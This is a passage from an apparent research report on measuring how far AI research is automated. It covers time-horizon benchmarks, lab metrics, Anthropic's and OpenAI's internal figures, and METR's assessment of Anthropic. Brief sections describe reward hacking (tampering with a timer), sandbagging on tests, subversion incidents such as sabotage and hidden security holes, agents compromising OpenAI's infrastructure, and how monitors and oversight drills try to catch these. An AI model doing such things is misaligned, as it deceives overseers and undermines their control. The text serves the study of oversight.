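| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours | Cotra |
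| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5–55 hours | METR |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | about a work week | not given | Faisal |

From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months. In January 2026 METR estimated that recent growth was faster, with a doubling time of 131 days (interval 107 to 161) for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024.

Part of that change came from the tasks themselves, because METR had just enlarged its suite from 170 to 228. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and GPT-5's rose by 55%. The doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131, although the two calculations used mostly the same models. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

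The trend has nevertheless been a useful, if conservative, guide. Cotra calculated that the long-run pace implied a horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026. In January her median forecast was 24 hours and her 80th percentile was about 40. If a work week is 40 hours, the November reading is about twice what the long-run trend implied and close to her 80th percentile.

### Where the scale runs out

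Suppose a stronger model attempts the same 40 tasks. It succeeds at every task of up to an hour, nine of the four-hour tasks and eight of the 16-hour tasks. The fitted horizon is 52 hours, more than three times the length of the longest task. If the model had completed one more 16-hour task, the horizon would have been 190 hours. For the weaker model in the table, one more success at 16 hours would have raised the horizon only from 140 to 167 minutes.

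Something similar happened with Claude Opus 4.6. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed the model's estimate, which he remembered as 14.5 hours, to eight or 20. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it also posted a notice that its suite could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. The interval for Mythos Preview lies entirely inside the one for Opus 4.6, so a monitor relying only on these results couldn't be sure that the newer model was better at long tasks.

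Adding longer tasks would help, but paying people to attempt them is expensive. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost $8,000 or more. Few experienced programmers can also leave their jobs for a month to try it. As of January 2026, METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or longer, and the lengths of the other 26 were estimates. The upper part of the scale, where today's best models are, therefore depends heavily on estimates of how long people would take.

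### METR's November 2026 update

METR tried to extend the scale in an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The new suite includes tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and others that are more open-ended. The exponential trend continued on the longer tasks. According to Faisal, the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

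The models did much worse when the work required judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which retells a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two tests of such work. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored them and found none useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

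A likely reason is that developers train models heavily on mathematics and code, where a program can check each answer. Rewarding a model for choosing a good research direction is much harder, because it may take months to find out whether the choice was good. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long been sceptical of benchmark results, welcomed the new tests and wasn't surprised by the poor scores.

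For a monitor, the models' failure at designing evaluations may be more informative than another doubling of the time horizon. Anthropic says the remaining gap between Claude and its researchers is in judgement, and designing an evaluation is real AI research that requires a lot of judgement. But the test relies on the opinions of METR's staff, so it is slower and harder for others to repeat than an automatically scored test. The update also covers only public models, so it doesn't measure stronger ones that a company has kept for internal use.

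### How much the method affects the answer

Kinniment and colleagues included robustness checks in the update, and other analysts have examined the time-horizon method independently. METR treats human task times as exact, which is a possible source of error. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in those times, which widened the intervals around the horizons by 14%. Counting people's failed attempts as well as their successes raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people moved them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

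The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that doubles every horizon doesn't change the growth rate. But ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out that METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people. Those people would have finished sooner, making the longest tasks look shorter than they are, so horizons would be growing faster than the chart shows.

Human time may also be a poor measure of difficulty for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between two and 30 minutes, but the steady relationship held fairly well outside that range. Going from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both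 are tenfold increases. Much of the apparent progress between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet falls in this easier range, so a constant doubling time may not mean a constant rate of improvement.

*How to game the METR plot*, a blog post from late 2025, objects that all of that year's progress was on tasks of one to four hours, of which METR had only 14. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed every task between two and four hours, but there were only six, mostly cybersecurity contests. The post also suggests that the exponential trend comes from the logistic curve itself.

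A METR employee replied in the comments that other curves produce the same trend. He said this is because the lengths of METR's tasks are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale and models' raw scores rise at a roughly steady rate. Another commenter dropped the logistic curve and got a similar trend with wider intervals. This addresses the objection to the curve, but the shortage of tasks remains a problem. One of the original paper's authors put it near the top of his list of reasons why people misread time horizons.

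Converting scores to hours can also make progress look more dramatic than it feels. One commenter estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 completed about 75% of the tasks and GPT-5 about 70%, yet Opus 4.5 had roughly double the horizon. Whether five points or a doubling better describes the improvement depends on how much more useful a model becomes when it can do longer tasks, which the test doesn't measure.

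### Research work that has no test

The Georgetown workshop divided research work into levels, from engineering at the bottom to strategy at the top. In January 2026, Toner and colleagues looked for benchmarks at each level and found that tests were missing at some of them.

| Level | Available tests |
|---|---|
| Engineering | Several, including much of METR's suite |
| Experiments | A few, including MLE-bench and PaperBench |
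| Ideas | None that Toner and colleagues knew of; RE-Bench and METR's evaluation-design task cover small parts |
| Strategy | None that Toner and colleagues knew of |

Tests of a model's research ideas and strategy are hard to build because the model would need the same resources as a real research team, including working code for training and running models, datasets, and records of past experiments. The easiest way to get these is to copy a real project, but companies keep theirs private, and a public project may already be in the model's training data. A test of strategy might have to cover a whole research campaign, from the first idea to conclusions drawn from many experiments.

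This gap makes early warning harder, because there may be little evidence of progress at the highest levels until shortly before AI can do all the research. Toner and colleagues suggest measuring how long models take to get from one level to the next and using that to guess when they will reach the top level. That assumes the higher levels are about as far apart as the lower ones, which nobody has shown.

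Tests also leave out much of the difficulty of ordinary work. Toner and colleagues call tasks "messy" when the instructions are vague, when they depend on a lot of context or other people, or when success is hard to measure. Benchmarks include few such tasks, though they are common in research. Tests leave out learning on the job as well. A person who joins a project knows far more about it after six months, but current models don't accumulate skill in the same way, and there are few good measures of whether that is changing.

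METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the work as a whole than when a program scores it. Epoch AI got a similar result on tasks its own staff do. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on these tasks, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest scores of any model on Epoch's capabilities index. Epoch AI has also found that progress on several capability measures sped up around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, but it warns that the acceleration may not extend to work that is harder to check than programming and mathematics.

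The gap between horizons measured on benchmarks and those seen in internal work may be very large. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that benchmark-based horizons at 80% success are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI reports from its internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. He had to infer the benchmark horizons from Epoch index scores, so the exact multiples are uncertain. Even a threefold error in that conversion would leave a gap of more than tenfold.

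Including people in a test can make it more like real research. METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), gave participants eight hours to make a training script run faster and randomly assigned each of them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This is a small version of the randomised trial needed to estimate gain, the extra research output from a better model. The test remains useful even when models can complete the task alone, as long as the result can still be improved. But it covers a single engineering problem with an easily measured outcome, so it provides little evidence about the most advanced research tasks.

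### Leakage, cheating and hidden ability

A model that has seen a task or its solution during training can score well without being able to do similar work. METR keeps many of its tasks private, and when it tests openly available models, it uses hosting services that agree not to retain the data. But *How to game the METR plot* points out that descriptions of the tasks are public. A developer could train on similar problems to raise its model's score, or could raise the score unintentionally by training the same skills for customers. This training does make the model better at machine-learning engineering, but a monitor could wrongly assume that the model has improved equally at other tasks that take people the same amount of time.

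Models also sometimes cheat, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a model asked to make a program faster might tamper with the timer. METR looks for reward hacking with keyword searches, other AI models and manual checks, and several people review suspicious runs before it finalizes the score. It has also removed or rewritten tasks that were easy to exploit. Detecting reward hacking will get harder as tasks grow longer, because a month of an agent's work gives reviewers far more to read than an afternoon's.

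Some models can also tell that they are being tested, and might behave differently because of it. For measurements of research ability, the main danger is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it could. Sandbagging may cause a monitor to miss a real advance in ability, whereas leakage and most cheating make a model look too capable and may cause a false alarm.

Testers can look for sandbagging by making the test resemble ordinary work, or by comparing the results with the model's performance in ordinary use. They can also train the model briefly on similar tasks. A sudden jump in its score would suggest that it already had the ability, although it might instead have learned quickly. None of these checks is conclusive, and the comparison with ordinary use often requires records that only the developer has.

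## Measuring how much AI research is already done by AI

A model that passes a research test may still do little research, because staff don't trust it with the work or the company doesn't have enough chips to run it. To measure how much research AI does, a monitor needs records of the work itself, such as what the chips were running and how researchers spent the day. Companies hold nearly all of these records.

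### Fourteen metrics

The GovAI paper *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics, grouped into experiments on AI systems, surveys of staff, records of daily operations and facts about how a company is organised.

| Group | Metric | What somebody would record |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | Research tests | Scores on tasks such as reproducing papers |
| Experiments | Team comparisons | Results of people, AI and mixed teams on the same tasks |
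| Experiments | Oversight drills | How often monitoring catches an AI told to sabotage research |
| Experiments | Misalignment tests | How prone models are to cheating, sabotage or deception |
| Experiments | Compute efficiency | The yearly fall in compute needed for a fixed score |
| Surveys | Staff views | How people use AI and how much faster they think it makes them |
| Surveys | High-stakes decisions | AI's part in choices such as launching a training run |
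| Operations | Researcher time | Hours spent on each activity |
| Operations | Oversight retrospectives | Defects in AI-produced work, by how closely people reviewed it |
| Operations | Subversion incidents | Attempts by AI to undermine real research |
| Organisation | Headcount | Number, seniority and performance of researchers |
| Organisation | Compute distribution | How much compute each activity uses |
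| Organisation | Capital share | Compute as a percentage of research spending |
| Organisation | Permission lists | What AI may do without a person's approval |

Many of these metrics change only after a company has handed work to AI. They can also change little when research speeds up a lot, because the tasks humans still do limit the overall speed (Amdahl's law). Automating the last of those tasks might add only a percentage point or two to the automated share but make research many times faster.

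A company's research headcount is a late signal of automation. Researchers may become more valuable while AI does most of the work around them, so a company could keep hiring them until shortly before it no longer needs any.

### Compute and spending

Compute distribution is how a company divides its FLOP among training, experiments, testing, serving customers and internal inference (running finished models for its own staff). If agents take over research, internal inference should grow faster than the compute that serves customers, so comparing the two helps separate automation from ordinary business growth. Companies already track their compute closely, so most of the extra work would be labelling what each job was for.

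Anthropic published part of its research compute split in a September 2026 post, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. About 6% of that compute went to safety work in a sample week in July, according to the Chinese business journalist 吕 (2026) in *Anthropic公开AI研发自动化数据，透明化压力给到OpenAI等竞品*. That percentage probably understates Anthropic's safety effort, since safety research often needs less compute than training a frontier model.

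Coding agents' share of research compute can change for reasons unrelated to automation. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reports that in July the company shut down a service it used for training, after agents compromised its research infrastructure. Compute for reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error part of post-training, fell sharply. In August, OpenAI put its Astra model under tighter security. Astra's chip allocation fell another 59% in the following week, and other models received about 85% of what it had lost. If OpenAI's coding agents kept running as usual in July, their share of research compute rose even though they did no extra work.

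Capital share needs only two figures that a company's accountants already have:

capital share = research compute costs / total research spending

The capital share of a company's research spending should rise as the company pays for AI work in place of human work, but it can also rise for other reasons. Suppose a company spends $1 billion a year on research staff and $3 billion on research compute, $0.3 billion of which runs agents. Its capital share is 75%. If it spends $4 billion more the next year on a bigger training run and changes nothing else, its capital share rises to 87.5%, although AI does no more of the research than before. A monitor who also had the compute split could avoid mistaking this rise for automation, because the agents' share of compute would have dropped from 10% to about 4%.

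The capital share can just as easily fall in a year when AI takes on more of the work. Suppose the company skips the bigger run and doubles its use of agents, while the price of compute halves. It now spends $1.65 billion on compute, and its capital share falls to 62%.

OpenAI reported that its median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day in mid-August 2026. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI's November follow-up, gives a figure of $2,400. Both amounts are based on the list prices outside customers pay, so they may be well above OpenAI's own costs. They would also rise if researchers switched to a more expensive model for the same work.

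### Researchers' time and decisions

To measure how researchers spend their time, Chan and colleagues suggest software that recognises what is on a researcher's screen and sorts it into categories such as writing code, analysing results, directing an AI or reviewing its work. A steady shift from writing code to directing and reviewing would be strong evidence of automation. However, the software would miss thinking done away from the screen, and hours can also shift because the company changes its priorities. Staff may also object to being tracked.

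Time records would also show how closely people check the work. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that human review had become a bottleneck. If total review hours had stayed the same, reviewers would have spent an eighth as much time on each line. Claude now also reviews proposed changes. Anthropic found in a retrospective analysis that these reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

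The metric for high-stakes decisions covers strategy, the top level of research work, for which Toner and colleagues found no tests. Staff would fill in a short survey whenever they launched a large training run, divided compute between teams or decided to release a model. They would record whether AI had proposed the options, done the analysis, drafted the memo or made a recommendation that people adopted almost unchanged. A rise in adopted recommendations would suggest that AI was beginning to set strategy.

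The answers would be subjective, and staff might play down AI's role to protect their reputations. A manager who picks one of three plans may also feel that she made the decision, even if AI wrote all three. Because the answers would reveal a lot about a company's strategy, Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect them confidentially, perhaps as totals for the whole industry.

OpenAI sorted the text its agents produced by type of work and found that high-level planning was still a minimal fraction in August 2026. This is indirect evidence of how much planning AI does. Planning would be a small fraction of the text even if AI did all of it, because a decision to drop a project takes a paragraph, while the code for the project may run to thousands of lines.

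Anthropic has tested smaller decisions using records of real research sessions. It picked 129 moments when a researcher had gone down an unhelpful path, showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. The best model five months earlier scored 51%. In 127 other cases, where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were preferred only about 20% of the time. Claude can often improve on a researcher's mistakes, but that does not mean it has better judgement overall.

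### Counting attempts at subversion

A subversion incident is an attempt by an AI system to undermine the research it is working on, for example by sabotaging an experiment, hiding a security hole in code or manipulating test results. For each incident, a company would record what the system tried to do, how much freedom it had, how staff detected the attempt and how much damage it could have caused. The company would also judge whether the system was pursuing a goal or had misunderstood its instructions, which can be hard to tell.

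This metric measures how much supervision AI agents need when doing research, rather than how much research they do. The count will rise if models become less trustworthy, but also if agents do more work or monitoring improves, and it will fall if models become better at hiding from monitoring.

According to Anthropic's monitoring figures, its internal agents made more than a billion decisions in August 2026, and a system that checks actions before they happen blocked about 0.002% of them. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) puts the rate at about one in 47,000, which means more than 20,000 blocked actions in a month. Many of these may have been ordinary mistakes. A separate system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, and about 50 of them reach a human reviewer.

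Oversight drills can help correct the count of incidents for attempts that monitoring misses. If monitoring catches 80% of the attempts that testers stage, 40 detected incidents would suggest about 50 real attempts. This assumes that real attempts are as easy to catch as staged ones, which is least safe to assume for the most worrying models.

### A list of research tasks

Estimating the share of AI research done by AI requires a list of the tasks involved. Economists who study automation use O*NET, a US database that describes the tasks in about 1,000 occupations. Its closest entry to a frontier AI researcher includes duties as vague as developing "solutions involving computer hardware and software". Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes a more detailed list of over 60 tasks in six categories: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating.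 "Running", for example, includes watching training runs for problems and keeping large clusters of chips working.

Epoch AI's researchers split a task in two if AI seemed likely to automate its parts at very different times. They took particular care over tasks that require taste, such as deciding whether to scale up a new training method, because people disagree about how soon AI will be able to do them. They then rated how much of each task current AI does.

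| Level | AI's part in the task |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | Occasionally handy, for example for looking things up |
| 2 | Speeds up parts of the task, while a person does most of it and reviews everything |
| 3 | Does large chunks under close direction, while a person makes the decisions and fits the pieces together |
| 4 | Does most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves |
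| 5 | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

The ratings are Epoch AI's own judgements, which it calls quite subjective. Some of the tasks might also disappear before AI masters them. For example, people write memos to explain results, but AI systems doing research might share results in some other way. If AI finds a way to build better models that is nothing like human research, it might not be on a list drawn from human work.

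### Anthropic's 26%

Anthropic used Epoch AI's scale for its headline estimate. By August 2026, Claude was leading about 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, where "leading" means level 4 on the scale. In Anthropic's example, a data pipeline fails overnight, and an engineer hands Claude the report and tells it to fix the problem. Claude reads the logs, finds the cause, writes and tests a repair, reruns the pipeline and writes up what happened.

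To get the figure, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July 2026 internal records, including Slack messages. It arranged the tasks in a tree with 542 nodes, 378 of them at the finest level of detail. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude assigned the level.

No task reached level 5. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, so about two-thirds of it was at level 3. The headline figure of 26% is therefore sensitive to the line between "collaborates" and "leads", which Anthropic admits is subjective. A modest improvement in models, or a slightly more generous rater, could move a lot of work across that line. The 26% could therefore keep rising quickly without any task reaching level 5, which recursive self-improvement requires.

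Claude can rate thousands of tasks, but it may be consistently biased about its own work. Anthropic could check for this by having people rate a random sample without seeing Claude's ratings, and by repeating the exercise with another company's model. A sample from one month may also miss rare but very important decisions, such as the choice of design for the next model.

Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access to its internal data so that they can follow these figures. METR has already studied the company from inside, but according to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative.

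### OpenAI's 46%

OpenAI measures how often its agents succeed at real tasks its researchers give them. In October 2026 the agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of tasks involving inference code, which runs finished models (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*).

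The 46% fits the large gap that Naam calculated between time horizons on benchmarks and in OpenAI's internal work. The figure also depends on what researchers choose to delegate. Suppose an agent succeeds at 80% of easy jobs and 20% of hard ones, and a team gives it 90 easy jobs and 10 hard ones. It completes 74 of the 100. A better agent succeeds at 90% of easy jobs and 40% of hard ones, so the team gives it 50 of each, and it completes 65. The success rate has fallen because the team delegated more hard jobs, even though the new agent is better at both kinds. A monitor should therefore ask for the number and type of delegated tasks alongside the success rate.

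OpenAI's September post used an AI classifier to judge success and left out sessions whose outcome was uncertain. It also found that, in the six months to July, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

Usage has grown much faster than success. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that median use in its research department, measured by the amount of text the models produced, was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025. By mid-August, agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. That isn't equivalent to adding three researchers for every human one, since someone can start four agents on the same problem and throw away three of the results.

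A drop in researchers' requests for human help may be harder to misread than other signs that AI is doing research work. At OpenAI, posts have declined in one of the main channels where researchers ask other teams for technical help, and one team has stopped holding office hours for troubleshooting. As far as OpenAI knows, the questions haven't moved to another channel staffed by people. Researchers seem to be asking AI agents instead.

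OpenAI labelled its agents' work with Epoch AI's task categories, while Anthropic used Epoch AI's automation scale with its own task list. Their figures measure different things, so they can't show which company is closer to full automation.

### Why the share of code is a weak measure

The most widely quoted automation figure is the share of code that AI writes. At Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. By September its share was over 90%, according to a company filing cited in Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026).

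AI can write 90% of engineers' code without making them ten times as productive. A writer at Redwood Research, an AI safety group, guessed that the gain would be less than twofold, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very little value. Suppose an engineer writes 100 useful lines a day and then has AI add 900 lines of marginal value. AI now writes 90% of the code, but the engineer's useful output has hardly changed.

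Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the same work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but it would be wrong to count them as four years of labour saved, because no one would otherwise have spent four years on them.

Lines of code per engineer have the same problem. Anthropic says the eightfold rise it reported for the second quarter of 2026 almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. According to the filing, daily code contributions per engineer in the third quarter were more than 45 times the 2024 level. The two figures may not count exactly the same code, but it is hard to believe that engineers became five times as productive over one summer.

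The share of code written by AI can also rise by less than ten more percentage points, however much more of the research AI takes over. That makes it less informative than it was while it climbed from a few per cent to most of the code.

### Staff who feel faster

Companies also ask researchers how much AI helps them. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median reported speed-up with Mythos Preview was fourfold. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines an earlier Anthropic risk report, cites research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys.

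Programmers can misjudge how much AI speeds up their work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) describes a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025. Sixteen programmers listed 246 real tasks on software projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The programmers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer when they could use AI.

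The tools of early 2025 are far out of date, so the slowdown is weak evidence about current models. The misjudgement is still relevant, because the programmers' estimates were off by about 39 percentage points for work they had just finished.

METR began a larger trial later that year and reported on it in *We are changing our developer productivity experiment design* (2026). Programmers from the original trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, but both confidence intervals included zero. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. AI probably helps a lot with those tasks, so the trial likely underestimated the benefit. As AI becomes more useful, fewer people will agree to work without it. METR's later pilot avoids this problem by giving everyone AI and varying only the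 model.

Even an accurate figure for staff productivity wouldn't show how much faster research as a whole is going. Anthropic estimated that staff productivity would have to rise about 40-fold, roughly ten times the gain it had observed, for overall progress to double. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that a fivefold increase in the speed of human work would be enough, and cites a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which implies that the increase would have to be about eightfold.

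This disagreement greatly affects how to read the survey. If the pace of progress rises as a fixed power of the speed of staff, a fourfold gain for staff would make research 1.3 times as fast on Anthropic's estimate, 1.6 times on the AI Futures Project's and 1.8 times on Redwood's. All three figures are compatible with Anthropic's own conclusion in August 2026, reported in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast.

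### Measuring the results of research

Another approach is to check whether results are arriving faster, regardless of who does the work. OpenAI's researchers each ran more experiments in August 2026 than in any month since tracking began in January 2025. But they also had far more compute, and more experiments don't necessarily mean more discoveries.

Pretraining loss is closer to the result that matters. It measures how badly a base model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. If p is the probability that the model gave to the piece of text that actually came next, the loss is the average of −ln p. Researchers have found that it falls with compute, C, roughly as

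L = E + a / C^b

where E is a floor that no amount of compute can get below, and a and b are positive constants. If compute grows by the same factor every year, the distance to the floor shrinks by the same percentage every year. The yearly fall in loss therefore gets smaller.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI published its base models' loss on its own code. METR analysed the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) and calculated that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025.

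This is some of the strongest evidence that progress has sped up, and it doesn't rely on anyone's impression of their own productivity. Steady growth in compute can't explain it. Automating AI research might explain it, and the timing fits, because agents took on much more of the work in 2026. But a sudden increase in compute, better data or a good idea from a human researcher could also have caused it. Predicting code is only one skill, so the improvement may be smaller on other text.

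When AI progress accelerates, the cause matters, because it may not be automated research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its capabilities index began rising about 90% faster in April 2024, around when reasoning models arrived. Claude was then writing only a few per cent of Anthropic's code, so automated research is unlikely to explain the acceleration.

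A company could narrow down the causes by logging every improvement that goes into a new model and whether a person or an AI proposed it. Researchers could then retrain small models without the improvements AI proposed and measure how much of the progress disappears.

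## Outside assessors with access to company data

A company can let outsiders read records that it won't publish. In a high-access assessment, people from another organisation study a developer's internal data, interview its staff and publish their conclusions. The main example covering research automation is METR's study of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

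Anthropic invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public, as Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. The work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. METR held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes METR calling the access "unprecedented". The access included the company's own analyses of how much AI was speeding it up, and forecasts of how a future model would perform.

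Anthropic could refuse individual requests. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR also neither requested nor received access to unreleased models, so it had to take their scores from Anthropic's records. METR did learn when each model, including some never released, became available to most of Anthropic's staff.

METR could also compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speed-up at less than twofold. Brinsa reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

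### Scores rising about twice as fast

The published estimate relies on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's index gives each model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and chooses the values that best reproduce the scores models actually got:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(C − D)))

Here k is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. Two models can be placed on the scale even if they were tested on different benchmarks, as long as other models' results link those benchmarks.

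METR compared how fast AECI scores had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose before.

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, as a multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other reasonable choices of method | 1.1–2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement of Anthropic | about 2; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

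In the main analysis, Anthropic made as much progress in one year as it would have made in about two years at its earlier pace. The 95% interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumption about how task difficulty is spread within a benchmark. Changing that assumption gives estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 years, and most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well.

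How much capability a gain in benchmark score represents depends on the spread of task difficulty. Suppose one model raises the score from 50% to 55%, and a later one raises it from 90% to 95%. Under the formula above, the second gain represents 3.7 times as much added capability as the first. If task difficulties follow a bell curve instead, it represents 2.9 times as much. The two assumptions differ most near the top of a benchmark, and METR warns that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated.

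The earlier period may also be a poor baseline. METR's baseline begins in March 2024, about when Epoch AI dates the previous acceleration, so it should already include most of the boost from reasoning models. But Anthropic seems to have had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which would make the later rise look steeper. That may partly explain why the figure across all developers is lower, at 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations from METR: Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Anthropic may also have sped up more than its rivals, in which case an assessment of one company would be a poor guide to the industry.

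It is also unclear whether progress became steadily faster or jumped once, when the Mythos models arrived. A single jump would give little reason to expect further acceleration. Mowshowitz writes that the single-jump account is defensible with public models alone, but hard to sustain with the unreleased models that METR added to the chart. In *dprkay's Shortform*, forum user dprkay (2026) refitted the chart with both a jump and a change of slope. This matched the data quite well, with progress after the jump 1.63 times as fast as before. So part of the 1.9 figure may be a one-off gain, but progress still seems to have accelerated apart from that gain.

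METR based its overall judgement of "about twice as fast" partly on non-public evidence. Most of the team agreed with it. The judgement applies to well-specified tasks, the kind on which time horizons have also grown fastest, and METR is unsure how far it applies to broader work.

### How much of it is due to AI

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If the pace doubled, it would have reached only about 1.2 times its old level without AI's contribution.

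METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part when the pace first picked up in late 2025, but that AI had since become the main factor. However, the 80% figure is a subjective estimate that METR calls substantially uncertain. The reasons for attributing the continuing acceleration to AI are redacted, according to Ajeya Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Cotra works at METR but had no part in the project and hasn't seen the unredacted version.

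The remaining evidence is mostly what Anthropic staff told METR. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more ideas. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor in the acceleration. In informal Slack polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave the polls very little weight, and staff did not agree on how much of the acceleration came from AI.

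Cotra checks whether a twelvefold gain for staff is consistent with a doubling of progress. A model's capability depends on training compute and algorithmic efficiency. If each normally supplies half of the growth and only algorithms speed up, they have to improve three times as fast for total progress to double. If algorithms normally supply two-thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. She allows for a factor of two to three. Algorithmic progress in turn depends on labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and compute for experiments grows no faster than before, labour has to speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easier ones, so she guesses that the gain now needed is about tenfold.

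That is close to the poll results, but Anthropic estimates that each doubling of the pace of progress takes a 40-fold gain, so a twelvefold gain would make progress only 1.6 times as fast. If METR is right about both the doubling and AI's share of it, either the poll results are much too low or Anthropic's estimate is too high. Given how people usually answer such polls, it seems more likely that Anthropic's estimate is too high.

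The most specific challenge to the 80% comes from Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but a company whose researchers have become more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more compute for experiments too. He uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

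If both inputs grow 2.5-fold relative to their old trend, software progress runs 2.5 times as fast. With the extra labour alone, it would run 1.66 times as fast, so labour accounts for 44% of the increase. Tadepalli's own calculation also puts AI's share below 50%, and he concludes that limits on research compute would slow progress more than METR's figure suggests.

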